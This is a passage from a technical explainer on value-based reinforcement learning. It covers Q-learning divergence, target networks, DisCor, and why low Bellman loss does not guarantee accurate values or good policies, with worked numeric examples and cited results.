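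This growth comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three stops the growth in this example. If each state had its own table entry, updates to state 1 would not change the value of state 2. With Monte Carlo targets, every target would be 0 and $w$ would shrink. With on-policy data, training would also update state 2, which would lower $w$.

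How often training must update state 2 to shrink $w$ depends on $\gamma$. The TD error there is $-2(1-\gamma)w$, and the prediction changes by twice any change in $w$, so each update changes $w$ by $-4\alpha(1-\gamma)w$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an update to state 1 adds $0.98\alpha w$ and an update to state 2 removes only $0.04\alpha w$. The weight therefore shrinks only if state 2 gets at least 25 updates for each update to state 1. An agent that stays in state 2 for a long time provides enough updates, but records that end soon after reaching state 2 do not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the case where 99% of the data come from state 1, in which the average update adds about $0.97\alpha w$.

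*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a larger counterexample. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2023) describes it as having seven states, two actions and 14 weights, as many weights as state-action pairs. Those weights can represent any set of values, but Q-learning still diverges. It would converge on the same data with a table of 14 entries. In both examples, the estimates diverge because they share weights, so updating one estimate changes others, and the mix of updates does not correct those changes.

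More weights can also help. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable weight $u$ to the two-state example, making each state's value $w$ times the sum of $u$ and the state's original factor. With this change, the values first grew and then returned to 0.

Learning on-policy does not fully protect neural networks from instability. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that two parts of the triad may be enough to cause it. Training can also fail without diverging. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists settings in which value-based methods, including Q-learning and Sarsa, either diverge or oscillate between the best and worst possible policies.

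### What a target network changes

With a target network, the weight in the two-state example moves towards $2\gamma w^{-}$, where $w^{-}$ is the weight at the last copy. With the same settings as before and a copy every 50 updates, the weight grows by a factor of about 1.98 between copies, compared with 107 over the same number of updates without the target network. It still reaches about 900 after ten copies, and no copying period would make it shrink.

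In Baird's example, a target network removes the divergence. The 14 weights can match all the targets, so if training fits them closely before each copy to the target network, each copy amounts to one exact round of Q-learning, which shrinks the largest error by the factor $\gamma$, as in the error recursion.

With fewer weights than state-action pairs, that argument fails. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri show this with an example that has two states and two actions. Whatever the current state, the first action leads to state 1 and the second to state 2. The rewards are 1 and 2 in state 1, and 2 and 4 in state 2. The estimates are the same four numbers multiplied by a single weight $\theta$. If the data contain all four pairs equally often, the best fit to the targets after each copy is

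$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 1 + 1.2\,\gamma\,\theta$$

for positive $\theta$. This diverges when $\gamma$ is above 5/6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, starting from $\theta = 0$, the highest estimate passes 100,000 within a hundred copies, although no policy can earn more than 40. The error recursion assumed that the network misses its targets by at most some fixed $\varepsilon$. Here the misses grow with the estimates, so the recursion gives no bound.

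The remedy in the same paper is truncation, in which the algorithm clips the target network's estimates to the range that true values can have before using them. In the example, the range ends at 40, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the weight settles at about 12.3.

| State and action | True value | Estimate with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, first action | 35.2 | 12.3 |
| State 1, second action | 38.0 | 24.6 |
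| State 2, first action | 36.2 | 24.6 |
| State 2, second action | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The estimates no longer diverge and the greedy policy is optimal, but one estimate is almost 23 too low. Stable estimates can therefore rank the actions correctly and still be useless for measuring how much each action is worth.

Chen and colleagues prove that the method is stable under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
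- The estimates are linear in the weights, with no redundant features.
- The behaviour policy takes every action in every state with some probability, can get from any state to any other, and does not cycle with a fixed period.
- The learning rates are suitable and there are enough updates between copies.

The expected largest value error is then at most $E/(1-\gamma)$, plus a term that shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ with each copy and a term for sampling noise. $E$ is the largest error the approximator can make when fitting targets built from any clipped set of estimates.

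The greedy policy's return can fall short of the optimum by up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the value error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $E = 0.01$, the value error is at most 1 in the limit, which allows a loss of 200. No return can exceed 100, so the bound does not rule out any possible loss. The theorem also does not cover deep networks, or records like those from the junction, where no driver swerved.

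Other results guarantee stability under different conditions. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) studies linear Q-learning without a target network or clipping. It builds on Sean Meyn's 2024 proof that the weights stay bounded if the agent chooses its own actions in a particular way. The agent mostly favours actions with higher estimates, but it becomes less sensitive to the size of those estimates as the weights grow, and it sometimes picks an action at random. Liu and colleagues show how quickly the average squared weight falls to a bounded level. This does not contradict the two-state example, where the mix of data stays the same however large the weight becomes. The result does not guarantee correct values, and it does not apply to fixed records, because the behaviour policy that produced them cannot respond to the estimates.

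*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves convergence for nonlinear functions with off-policy data, under some regularity conditions and if the copying frequency is well tuned. When training updates only state 1, no copying frequency makes the two-state example converge, so it must violate those conditions.

### How often deep Q-networks diverge

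In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how common the problem was in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded this bound.

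| Method | Selects the next action | Evaluates it | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Current network | 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current network | Target network | About 10% |

The standard DQN target, which uses the target network to both select and evaluate the next action, was also among the most stable. Inverse double Q-learning, included only for this comparison, reduces maximization bias but bootstraps on the network being trained. The gap between 33% and 10% therefore suggests that keeping the target fixed helps apart from any reduction in maximization bias.

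The value estimates did not grow without bound in any run. They often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the extra weight. The networks had many weights to adjust, and the agents kept collecting data.

Q-learning runs produced impossible values far less often when they relied less on bootstrapping. The rate was 94% with one-step targets and 21% with ten-step targets. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large TD errors more often, which shifts the data further from the policy's own. It raised the rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. The rate for Q-learning also rose with network size, from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones, although the larger networks played better. The team had expected larger networks to be more stable because they might behave more like lookup tables.

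Runs with impossible value estimates tended to score badly, but some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the ranking of the actions stayed intact. The best single configuration used the plain Q-learning target, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

The threshold of 100 detects only values that are impossible in any game. It would miss an estimate of 90 for an action worth 1, so the low rate for double Q-learning is evidence against runaway growth but little evidence of accuracy.

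### A loop that starts with a reward

A newer account describes a loop that inflates values up to a limit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, call it a self-reinforcing trap. A typical network for Atari has shared layers that process the image and a separate output for each action. Two consecutive frames look almost the same, so the network gives an action nearly the same value in both. Suppose the replay memory holds a transition in which action $a$ earned a positive reward $r$. The loop then runs as follows:

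1. The update raises $Q(s,a)$.
2. Because $s'$ resembles $s$, this also raises $Q(s',a)$.
3. The maximum in the target now tends to select $a$ in $s'$.
4. The target becomes $r + \gamma Q(s',a)$, which is higher than before, and the next update raises $Q(s,a)$ again.

If the two estimates stay equal and the maximum always selects $a$, each round replaces $Q$ with $r + \gamma Q$, so $Q$ approaches $r/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the action earns 1 once and nothing afterwards, so its true value is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting estimate of 0, the estimate is 9.6 after ten rounds and 63 after a hundred, and it approaches 100. In the sixth round, it exceeds the value of an alternative worth 5.

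The limit depends heavily on the assumption that the two estimates are equal. If the network gives the action $c$ times as high a value in $s'$ as in $s$, the limit becomes $r/(1-\gamma c)$. With $c = 0.9$, it is about 9 instead of 100. With $c$ above $1/\gamma$, or about 1.01, there is no limit, as in the two-state example, where $c = 2$. The argument also assumes that only one transition is replayed. In real training, other transitions that start from $s'$ would pull $Q(s',a)$ towards their own targets.

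Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the game Alien and counted, in each batch of 32 transitions, how often the highest-rated action in the next state was the action just taken. With 18 possible actions, chance would produce about 1.8 matches per batch, but the count was consistently higher.

This is consistent with the proposed loop but does not establish it. Even without the loop, an agent moving the right way along a corridor should choose the same action again, and the recorded actions mostly came from earlier versions of the same greedy policy. The count also includes transitions without a reward, where the loop should not arise. Comparing rewarded with unrewarded transitions, or value estimates with the returns that followed, would test the explanation more directly.

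The paper's remedy is to exclude the recorded action from the maximum whenever the transition had a positive reward. This makes the target wrong when the best choice is to repeat the action. Suppose an agent can press a button for a reward of 1 at every step, forever, or pause for a step and earn nothing. The true value of pressing is $r/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The rule computes the target for pressing as if the agent will pause next, so the estimate settles at $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 50.

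Chen and colleagues tested the agent without the rule in four games. The rule clearly helped in Alien. It made less difference in Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout, and in some cases the agent did as well or slightly better without it. The researchers suggest that the loop does more harm where rewards are frequent and may strengthen a weak learning signal where rewards are rare.

Their full method also uses 16 networks that select actions for one another, caps the targets using returns along greedy trajectories, and resets a layer when a few of its weights become much larger than the rest. They compared it with BBF, a strong earlier method, on Atari-100K, which allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. A score of 1 is human level, and the middle-half average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

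| Method | Mean | Median | Middle-half average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |

On Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, the full method averaged 0.40 on unseen levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO, a standard method. These scores show that the full method is competitive, but they are weak evidence for the loop because most of the method's components address other problems.

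### Correction through experience

In a second feedback loop, the value estimates determine the agent's actions, and those actions determine the data for the next estimates. This loop often corrects errors. If an agent overrates an action, it tries the action, observes a worse result than it predicted and lowers the estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this corrective feedback in *DisCor*.

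A greedy agent avoids actions it underrates, so it collects less data to correct their estimated values. An agent with 18 actions that picks one at random on a tenth of its steps tries a given low-rated action only about once in 180 steps.

An agent corrects value errors most reliably when each decision ends the episode, because the target is then the observed reward. With bootstrapping, the target depends on the agent's estimate for the next state. If that estimate is wrong, visiting the current state more often only moves its value closer to the wrong target. The agent has to correct the estimate for the next state first, and it may rarely visit that state.

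Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. Each episode starts at the root, and two choices lead to one of four leaves, where the agent receives the reward. Every episode updates the root, but an agent that chooses at random reaches a given leaf only one time in four, or about once in 500,000 episodes if the tree has twenty levels. Q-learning with a table would still converge eventually, but in their example states share weights, so the many updates near the root can undo a correction at a leaf before the agent returns to it.

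Researchers measured value errors during Q-learning in small problems where they could compute the optimal values. They trained a network with two hidden layers on every possible transition, weighting the transitions to imitate the data that the current policy or a replay memory would collect. With true values as targets, errors shrank most in the states the policy visited most often. With bootstrapped targets, errors in those states tended to grow for long periods. Weighting by the current policy sometimes led training to settle on poor values, even though the network could represent the right ones. Replay made this less common, but returns could still collapse after the policy had become nearly optimal.

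They also prove that in one family of problems with $2^H$ states, Q-learning needs at least on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds of exact fitting, if it converges at all. For $H = 20$, this lower bound is about a million at $\gamma = 0.5$ but only 1.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The difficulty can therefore be exponential in $H$, but the bound is weak for the discount factors that practitioners usually choose.

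DisCor, their remedy, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. A second network $\Delta$ estimates the error that has accumulated in each action value. Its own target is

$$|Q(s,a) - y| + \gamma\,\Delta(s',\hat a)$$

where $y$ is the Q-learning target and $\hat a$ is the action it assumes in $s'$. Each transition then gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\Delta(s',\hat a)/\tau\big)$$

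where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 5$, a transition with an estimated error of 5 in the next state counts 37% as much as one with no error there. Training therefore concentrates first on states near the end of an episode, where targets depend mostly on real rewards, and moves backwards as the estimates improve.

When one policy had to learn ten simulated robot tasks together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than that of SAC, the actor-critic method it modified. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three for SAC. DisCor also usually improved DQN's performance in the three Atari games tested. Prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often, did poorly on a separate set of six robot tasks. A large TD error may come from a wrong target, in which case sampling that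 transition more often spreads the error.

In the small problems, DisCor did better when it used the true errors than when it estimated them, so the estimates are imperfect. They are also bootstrapped. At the original junction, every recorded TD error is zero. The estimated error for the shortcut would depend on the second network's output for swerving, and no data have trained that output.

### When the agent cannot try the action

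An offline learner never gets this correction, because its choices produce no new data. That is why offline methods restrict or penalise unrecorded actions.

When trying an action is itself dangerous, the loop still works, but each correction requires an accident. At the junction, one crash was enough with a learning rate of 0.5, but with a rate of 0.01 and one update per crash, a tabular agent would need seven. The correction also may not last, because once newer transitions have replaced the crash in the replay memory, updates to a network's shared weights may raise the estimate for swerving again. The agent would then have to crash again to correct it.

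Rare failures are even worse, because most trials make the action look safe. Showing with 95% confidence that swerving causes a crash less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a crash. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a vehicle would crash three times, on average, in that many attempts.

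## What a low training loss shows about the policy

When an agent cannot try out its policy, the training loss is often the main evidence of how well it learned. A low loss would show that the policy is good if it implied small Bellman errors, small Bellman errors implied accurate values, and accurate values implied good choices. Each inference requires conditions that the loss cannot establish.

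### From the loss to the Bellman error

From here on, the Bellman error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is prediction minus expected target, the reverse of the earlier sign convention, so a positive error means that the prediction is above its target. If $y$ is the target, the expected squared TD error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] = \varepsilon(s,a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

A correct value estimate can still have a high loss. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance and ends the episode, the correct estimate is 5, and its expected squared-error loss is 25.

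A large network that sees each state only once can reach a low training loss by memorising the outcomes, even if its value estimates are inaccurate. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability in every state, the network might predict whichever reward it saw. The training loss would be zero, although the Bellman error would be 5 in every state. On fresh outcomes from the same states, the average squared error would be 50, which would reveal the problem.

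The target's variance also depends on the value estimates, because the target includes one of them. In the earlier process that moves from A to B or C, the wrong values of 0.75 and 0.25 gave a lower loss than the true values because they make A's target vary less. But they have Bellman errors of −0.25 at B and +0.25 at C, while the true values have none.

Sampling two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state would remove the variance. If they give targets $y_1$ and $y_2$, the average of $(Q-y_1)(Q-y_2)$ equals $\varepsilon(s,a)^2$. A simulator can return to a state and draw a second outcome, but a record of a road trip or a hospital stay usually contains only one. This is called the double-sampling problem. A DQN avoids the resulting bias in its updates by stopping the gradient at the target, but its loss still includes the variance. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto,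 Meger and colleagues, 2022) also cites examples from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in which the state description is ambiguous and no amount of data determines the Bellman error.

A target network also complicates the loss, which now compares the current estimates with targets built from older ones. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so that with $\gamma = 0.99$ its true value is 100. If the target network's estimate is 50, the target is 50.5. A network that outputs 50.5 has a loss of zero but is wrong by almost 50. The target rises to about 51 only after the program copies that network's weights into the target network.

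None of these problems occurs at the junction, where the outcomes are certain and the estimates have stopped changing. The table gives the errors at the junction, with value errors measured against the greedy policy, which swerves at B.

| State and action | In the records | Estimate | Target | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, shortcut | Yes | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 | 100.8 |
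| J, long way | Yes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| End of the long way | Yes | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, brake | Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, swerve | No | 12 | −100 | 112 | 112 |

The loss on the records is zero. It would also be zero on held-out records from the same drivers, so the usual check for overfitting would not reveal a problem. Any estimate $x$ above 5 for swerving, not just +12, fits the records perfectly when paired with $0.9x$ for the shortcut. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the target policy can get from a recorded transition to a state and action missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data.

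The loss can even penalise a correct value. If the network gave the shortcut its true value under the greedy policy, −90, the target would still be 10.8. The squared TD error would be about 10,000, and training would soon overwrite the correct value.

### From the Bellman error to the value error

Now suppose that the Bellman error is known for every state and action, including the unrecorded ones. Let $\pi$ be a fixed policy and let $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)$ be the value error. By the definition of the Bellman error,

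$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big] + \varepsilon(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ chooses $a'$. The true values satisfy the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta(s,a) = \varepsilon(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

The same holds for Q-learning if $\pi$ is the greedy policy of $Q$, because the maximum in the target is then the estimate for the action that $\pi$ takes. Applying the equation to $\Delta(s',a')$, and so on down the path, gives

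$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\varepsilon_0 + \gamma\,\varepsilon_1 + \gamma^2 \varepsilon_2 + \dots\big]$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the Bellman error at the state and action that $\pi$ reaches after $t$ steps. A value error is thus the discounted total of the Bellman errors that lie ahead. For the shortcut it is $0 + 0.9 \times 112 = 100.8$, as in the table.

If the largest Bellman error has size $\varepsilon$, this total cannot exceed $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. There is also a lower limit. Since $\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$, no Bellman error can be larger than $1+\gamma$ times the largest value error. Together,

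$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \max_{s,a}|\Delta(s,a)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest value error is somewhere between about 0.5 and 100.

Both ends of this range are possible. If every estimate is 100 too high, each prediction is 100 too high and each target is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. The Bellman error is also 1 if a process alternates between two states, with one estimate 0.503 too high and the other 0.503 too low, because the prediction and the target then err in opposite directions. Errors of the same sign mostly cancel when the target is subtracted from the prediction, so they barely show in the loss. Bootstrapping tends to produce such errors because it copies errors from later states to earlier ones.

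A uniform error of 100 would not change the greedy policy. But the loss can be low as long as errors are similar along each path, even if they differ between paths. Suppose two roads leave a fork and each takes 100 steps. Every estimate on the first road is 0.01 above its target, and every estimate on the second is 0.01 below. At the fork, the estimated value of the first road is then 0.63 too high and that of the second is 0.63 too low. The agent would choose the first road even if it were worth 1.2 less than the second, although the mean squared Bellman error is only 0.0001.

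### Experiments on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues measured both kinds of error on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained networks to estimate the values of one fixed expert policy, so no maximum was involved. The simulator and the policy were deterministic, which makes the TD error equal to the Bellman error and removes the double-sampling problem. The team compared three methods:

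- Bellman residual minimisation changes the prediction and the target together to reduce the gap between them.
- Fitted Q-evaluation moves the prediction towards a target that stays fixed for a while, as in a DQN.
- Monte Carlo regression fits the returns that the policy actually obtained.

In one test, each network trained on a single 1,000-step episode, so the data included every relevant transition. These are the average absolute errors for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner.

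| Method | Bellman error | Value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 | 57 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 12 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1 |

Here the ranking by Bellman error was the exact reverse of the ranking by value error. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the two rankings agreed. Across all five robots, however, the value error was 38 to 77 times the Bellman error with direct minimisation and 0.7 to 1.5 times with Monte Carlo regression. A Bellman error of 0.4 could therefore accompany very different value errors, depending on how the network was trained.

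The team also trained networks on data from noisier versions of the expert. The noise level was both the probability of a completely random action and the standard deviation of the noise added to the other actions. The next table, again for HalfCheetah, lists Bellman errors as mean squares and value errors as fractions of the average true value, so the two are on different scales.

| Noise level | Direct minimisation, Bellman error | Direct minimisation, value error | Fitted, Bellman error | Fitted, value error |
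|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |

At the highest noise level, direct minimisation had a Bellman error of 0.09 and a value error of 0.50, while the fitted method had a Bellman error of 144 and a value error of 0.25. As the noise level increased from 0.1, direct minimisation's Bellman error fell and its value error rose. The fitted method had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots.

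Direct minimisation can reduce the loss by changing the estimated value of the expert's next action, and the noisy records contain no outcome for that action that could correct the estimate. On the noisiest data, the method's estimate hardly depended on the policy being evaluated. The method settled on the same value when the researchers replaced the expert with a policy from much earlier in training.

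Fitted Q-evaluation holds its targets fixed during each update, so it cannot reduce the loss by moving a target towards the prediction. Its estimates on the recorded transitions improve when the network generalises well enough that the discounted error in the targets is smaller than the current error. A DQN updates its estimates in the same way, so these results are evidence against using its loss to measure accuracy, but not evidence that its training objective is bad. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the loss from fitted Q-evaluation predicted value error no better than the Bellman error did.

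The Bellman error is still usable as a training objective when the data come from the target policy. The average value error is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average absolute Bellman error over the same data. Among networks the team trained by direct minimisation, the correlation between the two errors on such data was between 0.74 and 0.99. With fitted evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 for four robots but only 0.11 for Humanoid. When the team instead measured the errors on data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation for direct minimisation was negative for all five robots, so networks with lower Bellman errors tended to have less accurate values.

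Using data from the target policy still does not make different methods comparable. The critic for the language model described earlier also matched its targets closely on that model's own answers, but it did not predict which answers would succeed.

### From the value error to the policy

Suppose that every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value $q_*$. In some state, let $a$ be the best action and $b$ the action with the highest estimate. Since $Q(s,b) \ge Q(s,a)$,

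$$q_*(s,b) \;\ge\; Q(s,b)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; Q(s,a)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; q_*(s,a)-2\varepsilon$$

One greedy choice therefore costs at most $2\varepsilon$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent will go on choosing greedily. Let $L$ be the largest loss in return from any starting state. The loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ from the first choice plus $\gamma L$ from the rest, so $L \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma L$, and

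$$L \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Singh and Yee published this result for Q-learning in 1994 in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, extending an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. They were concerned that tiny errors might cause arbitrarily large losses, which the bound rules out.

The losses in return can still be severe. In the earlier button example, each press gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives nothing, so always pressing is worth 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Waiting once and then pressing forever is worth 99. If the estimate for pressing is 0.51 too low and the estimate for waiting is 0.51 too high, waiting looks slightly better. The agent then repeats this small mistake at every step and earns nothing, even though each estimate is off by only about half a percent.

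*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version of the bound for estimated state values, which has an extra factor of $\gamma$. It calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% value error allows a policy error of up to 198%, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, for more cautious agents that replace the average over next states with a measure of risk.

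Singh and Yee also warn that a policy may lose little return and still fail completely at the task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the goal is worth 0.0066 at the start, and a policy that never reaches it loses only that much.

### Repeated updates

The bound assumes a known limit on the value error, but in practice nobody knows $q_*$. The error recursion provides a limit if each round of updates misses its targets by at most $\varepsilon$, because the value error then settles at no more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The greedy policy's loss is therefore eventually at most

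$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is again 200, twice the highest possible return. To guarantee a loss of return of at most 5, every update would have to fit every target to within 0.00025.

The bound is nearly exact. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer and Lesner (2012) showed that the slightly smaller bound $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 198 with these numbers, cannot be improved for repeated value updates. Their example, taken from a textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, is a line of states numbered from 1. The process ends in state 1. In every other state, the agent can move down one state without penalty or stay and receive a penalty, so moving is always right. The penalty grows with the state's number towards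 1.98 per step.

In this example, the errors move along the line with the updates. In round $k$, the fit is 0.01 too low at state $k$, 0.01 too high at state $k+1$, and exact everywhere else. After many rounds, the estimates for these two states reach about −1 and +1, although both true values are 0. From state $k+1$, moving down then appears to be worth $0.99 \times (-1) = -0.99$, and staying appears to be worth the same, $-1.98 + 0.99 \times 1 = -0.99$. If the policy breaks this tie by staying, it stays forever and loses nearly 198. A real network is unlikely to make errors in such a damaging pattern, but the assumptions allow it. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) extends the result to a family of related algorithms.

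Scherrer and Lesner also found a way to reduce the loss without reducing the errors. The agent keeps the greedy policies from the last $m$ rounds and cycles through them, starting with the newest. The bound becomes

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}$$

which is 198 for one policy, about 21 for ten and about 3 for a hundred. In the example, each round's policy makes its mistake in a different state, so the agent stays once, pays 1.98 and then moves down under the next policy in the cycle. The cost is that the agent has to store many networks, and the result still requires a limit on the error at every state.

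### Action gaps

A greedy choice depends only on which estimate is highest. If the best action in a state is worth more than $2\varepsilon$ above every other action, and no estimate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the best action still has the highest estimate. If this holds in every state, the greedy policy is optimal. At B, the action gap between braking and swerving is 105, so errors of up to 52 in both estimates would not change the choice. At J, the gap between the long way and the shortcut is 2.7, so errors above 1.35 could reverse it.

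Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in 2011 to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their values are still far off. He assumed two actions per state and few states with small gaps. More precisely, among the states an optimal policy visits, the share with a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^{\zeta}$. The greedy policy chooses wrongly only where the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, and it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ there. The average loss per choice is therefore at most

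$$2\varepsilon \cdot c\,(2\varepsilon)^{\zeta}$$

With $\zeta = 1$, halving the value error cuts this limit to a quarter. On a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$, Farahmand found that the value error after $k$ rounds shrank like $\gamma^k$ and the loss like $\gamma^{1.85k}$. After 50 rounds, these factors are about 0.08 and 0.009.

The theorem converts the loss per choice into a loss in total return by multiplying it by a coefficient that compares the states other policies may reach with those an optimal policy visits. The coefficient can be infinite if the greedy policy can enter states that an optimal policy never visits. A large gap in the states usually visited therefore does not protect against bad choices in other states.

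Gaps are often small in tasks with many short steps, because one poor action reduces the total reward only slightly if good ones follow. In the button example, the gap is 1, while the difference between always pressing and always waiting is 100. Gaps can also vary greatly within a task. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports strong evidence that large differences in gap size impair learning. It hypothesises that minimising average squared error spreads the error fairly evenly over the states. An error of 0.01 in every state could then change which action the policy chooses where the gap is 0.001, but not where it is 1.

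Some researchers have therefore changed the update to widen the gaps. The operators in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) leave the optimal policy unchanged in principle and improved the performance of greedy policies in the paper's experiments. One of them, advantage learning, lowers each action's target by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between its estimate and the highest one. This helps if the right action already ranks first, but if a wrong action does, it lowers the right action's estimate further. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, if swerving wrongly ranks first at +12, the estimate for braking would settle at −2 instead of 5.

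*Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) also shows that advantage learning has a larger bound on its loss than the ordinary update unless the greedy policy is right in every round. The paper's clipped version applies advantage learning's extra term more selectively. In one test, it gave a mean action gap of 15.7, compared with 1.65 for the ordinary update. It found a good policy faster than advantage learning but more slowly than the ordinary update.

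### Average errors and coverage

All these bounds use the largest error over all state-action pairs. Training does not control this error because regression minimises an average, which can stay small even when one error is large. Over a million state-action pairs, a single error of 100 adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error.

The discounted total of Bellman errors shows which ones matter. Let $\pi$ be the greedy policy of $Q$ and $\pi_*$ an optimal policy. The return that $\pi$ loses from a given start is at most

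$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varepsilon_t\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varepsilon_t\Big]$$

The first sum is the overestimation along the learned policy's path. The second is subtracted, so it measures underestimation along the best path. At the junction, the first sum is 100.8 and the second is zero, so the bound is 100.8. The actual loss is $7.2 - (-90) = 97.2$.

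*Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) derives a similar inequality for state values. If no Bellman error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the policy's loss in value is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a hundred times smaller than the bound for repeated updates. The bounds differ because a Bellman error compares the final estimates with targets computed from those same estimates, while the error in each round uses targets from the round before. In the line example, the estimates never stop changing, so their Bellman errors stay large even though every fit is accurate to 0.01.

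Munos's purpose was to replace the largest error with the average error that regression minimises. This requires a link between the data and the paths in the inequality. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with a given state and action, and $d(s,a)$ the share of a policy's discounted visits. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

The policy's average squared error is then at most $C$ times the average over the data. At the junction, $C$ is infinite for the greedy policy because $\mu$ is zero for swerving. It is finite for the optimal policy because some drivers took the long way.

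When the action gap is large, a low loss can show that the policy's choice is right even with little coverage of the worse action. Suppose one in a thousand drivers at B had swerved and crashed. An estimate of +12 for swerving would then add $112^2/1000$, or about 12.5, to the mean squared error at B, which would be easy to notice. If that mean squared error were only 0.01, the estimate for swerving could be wrong by at most $\sqrt{0.01 \times 1000}$, or about 3.2. The action gap is 105, so the policy would still brake, which is the right choice.

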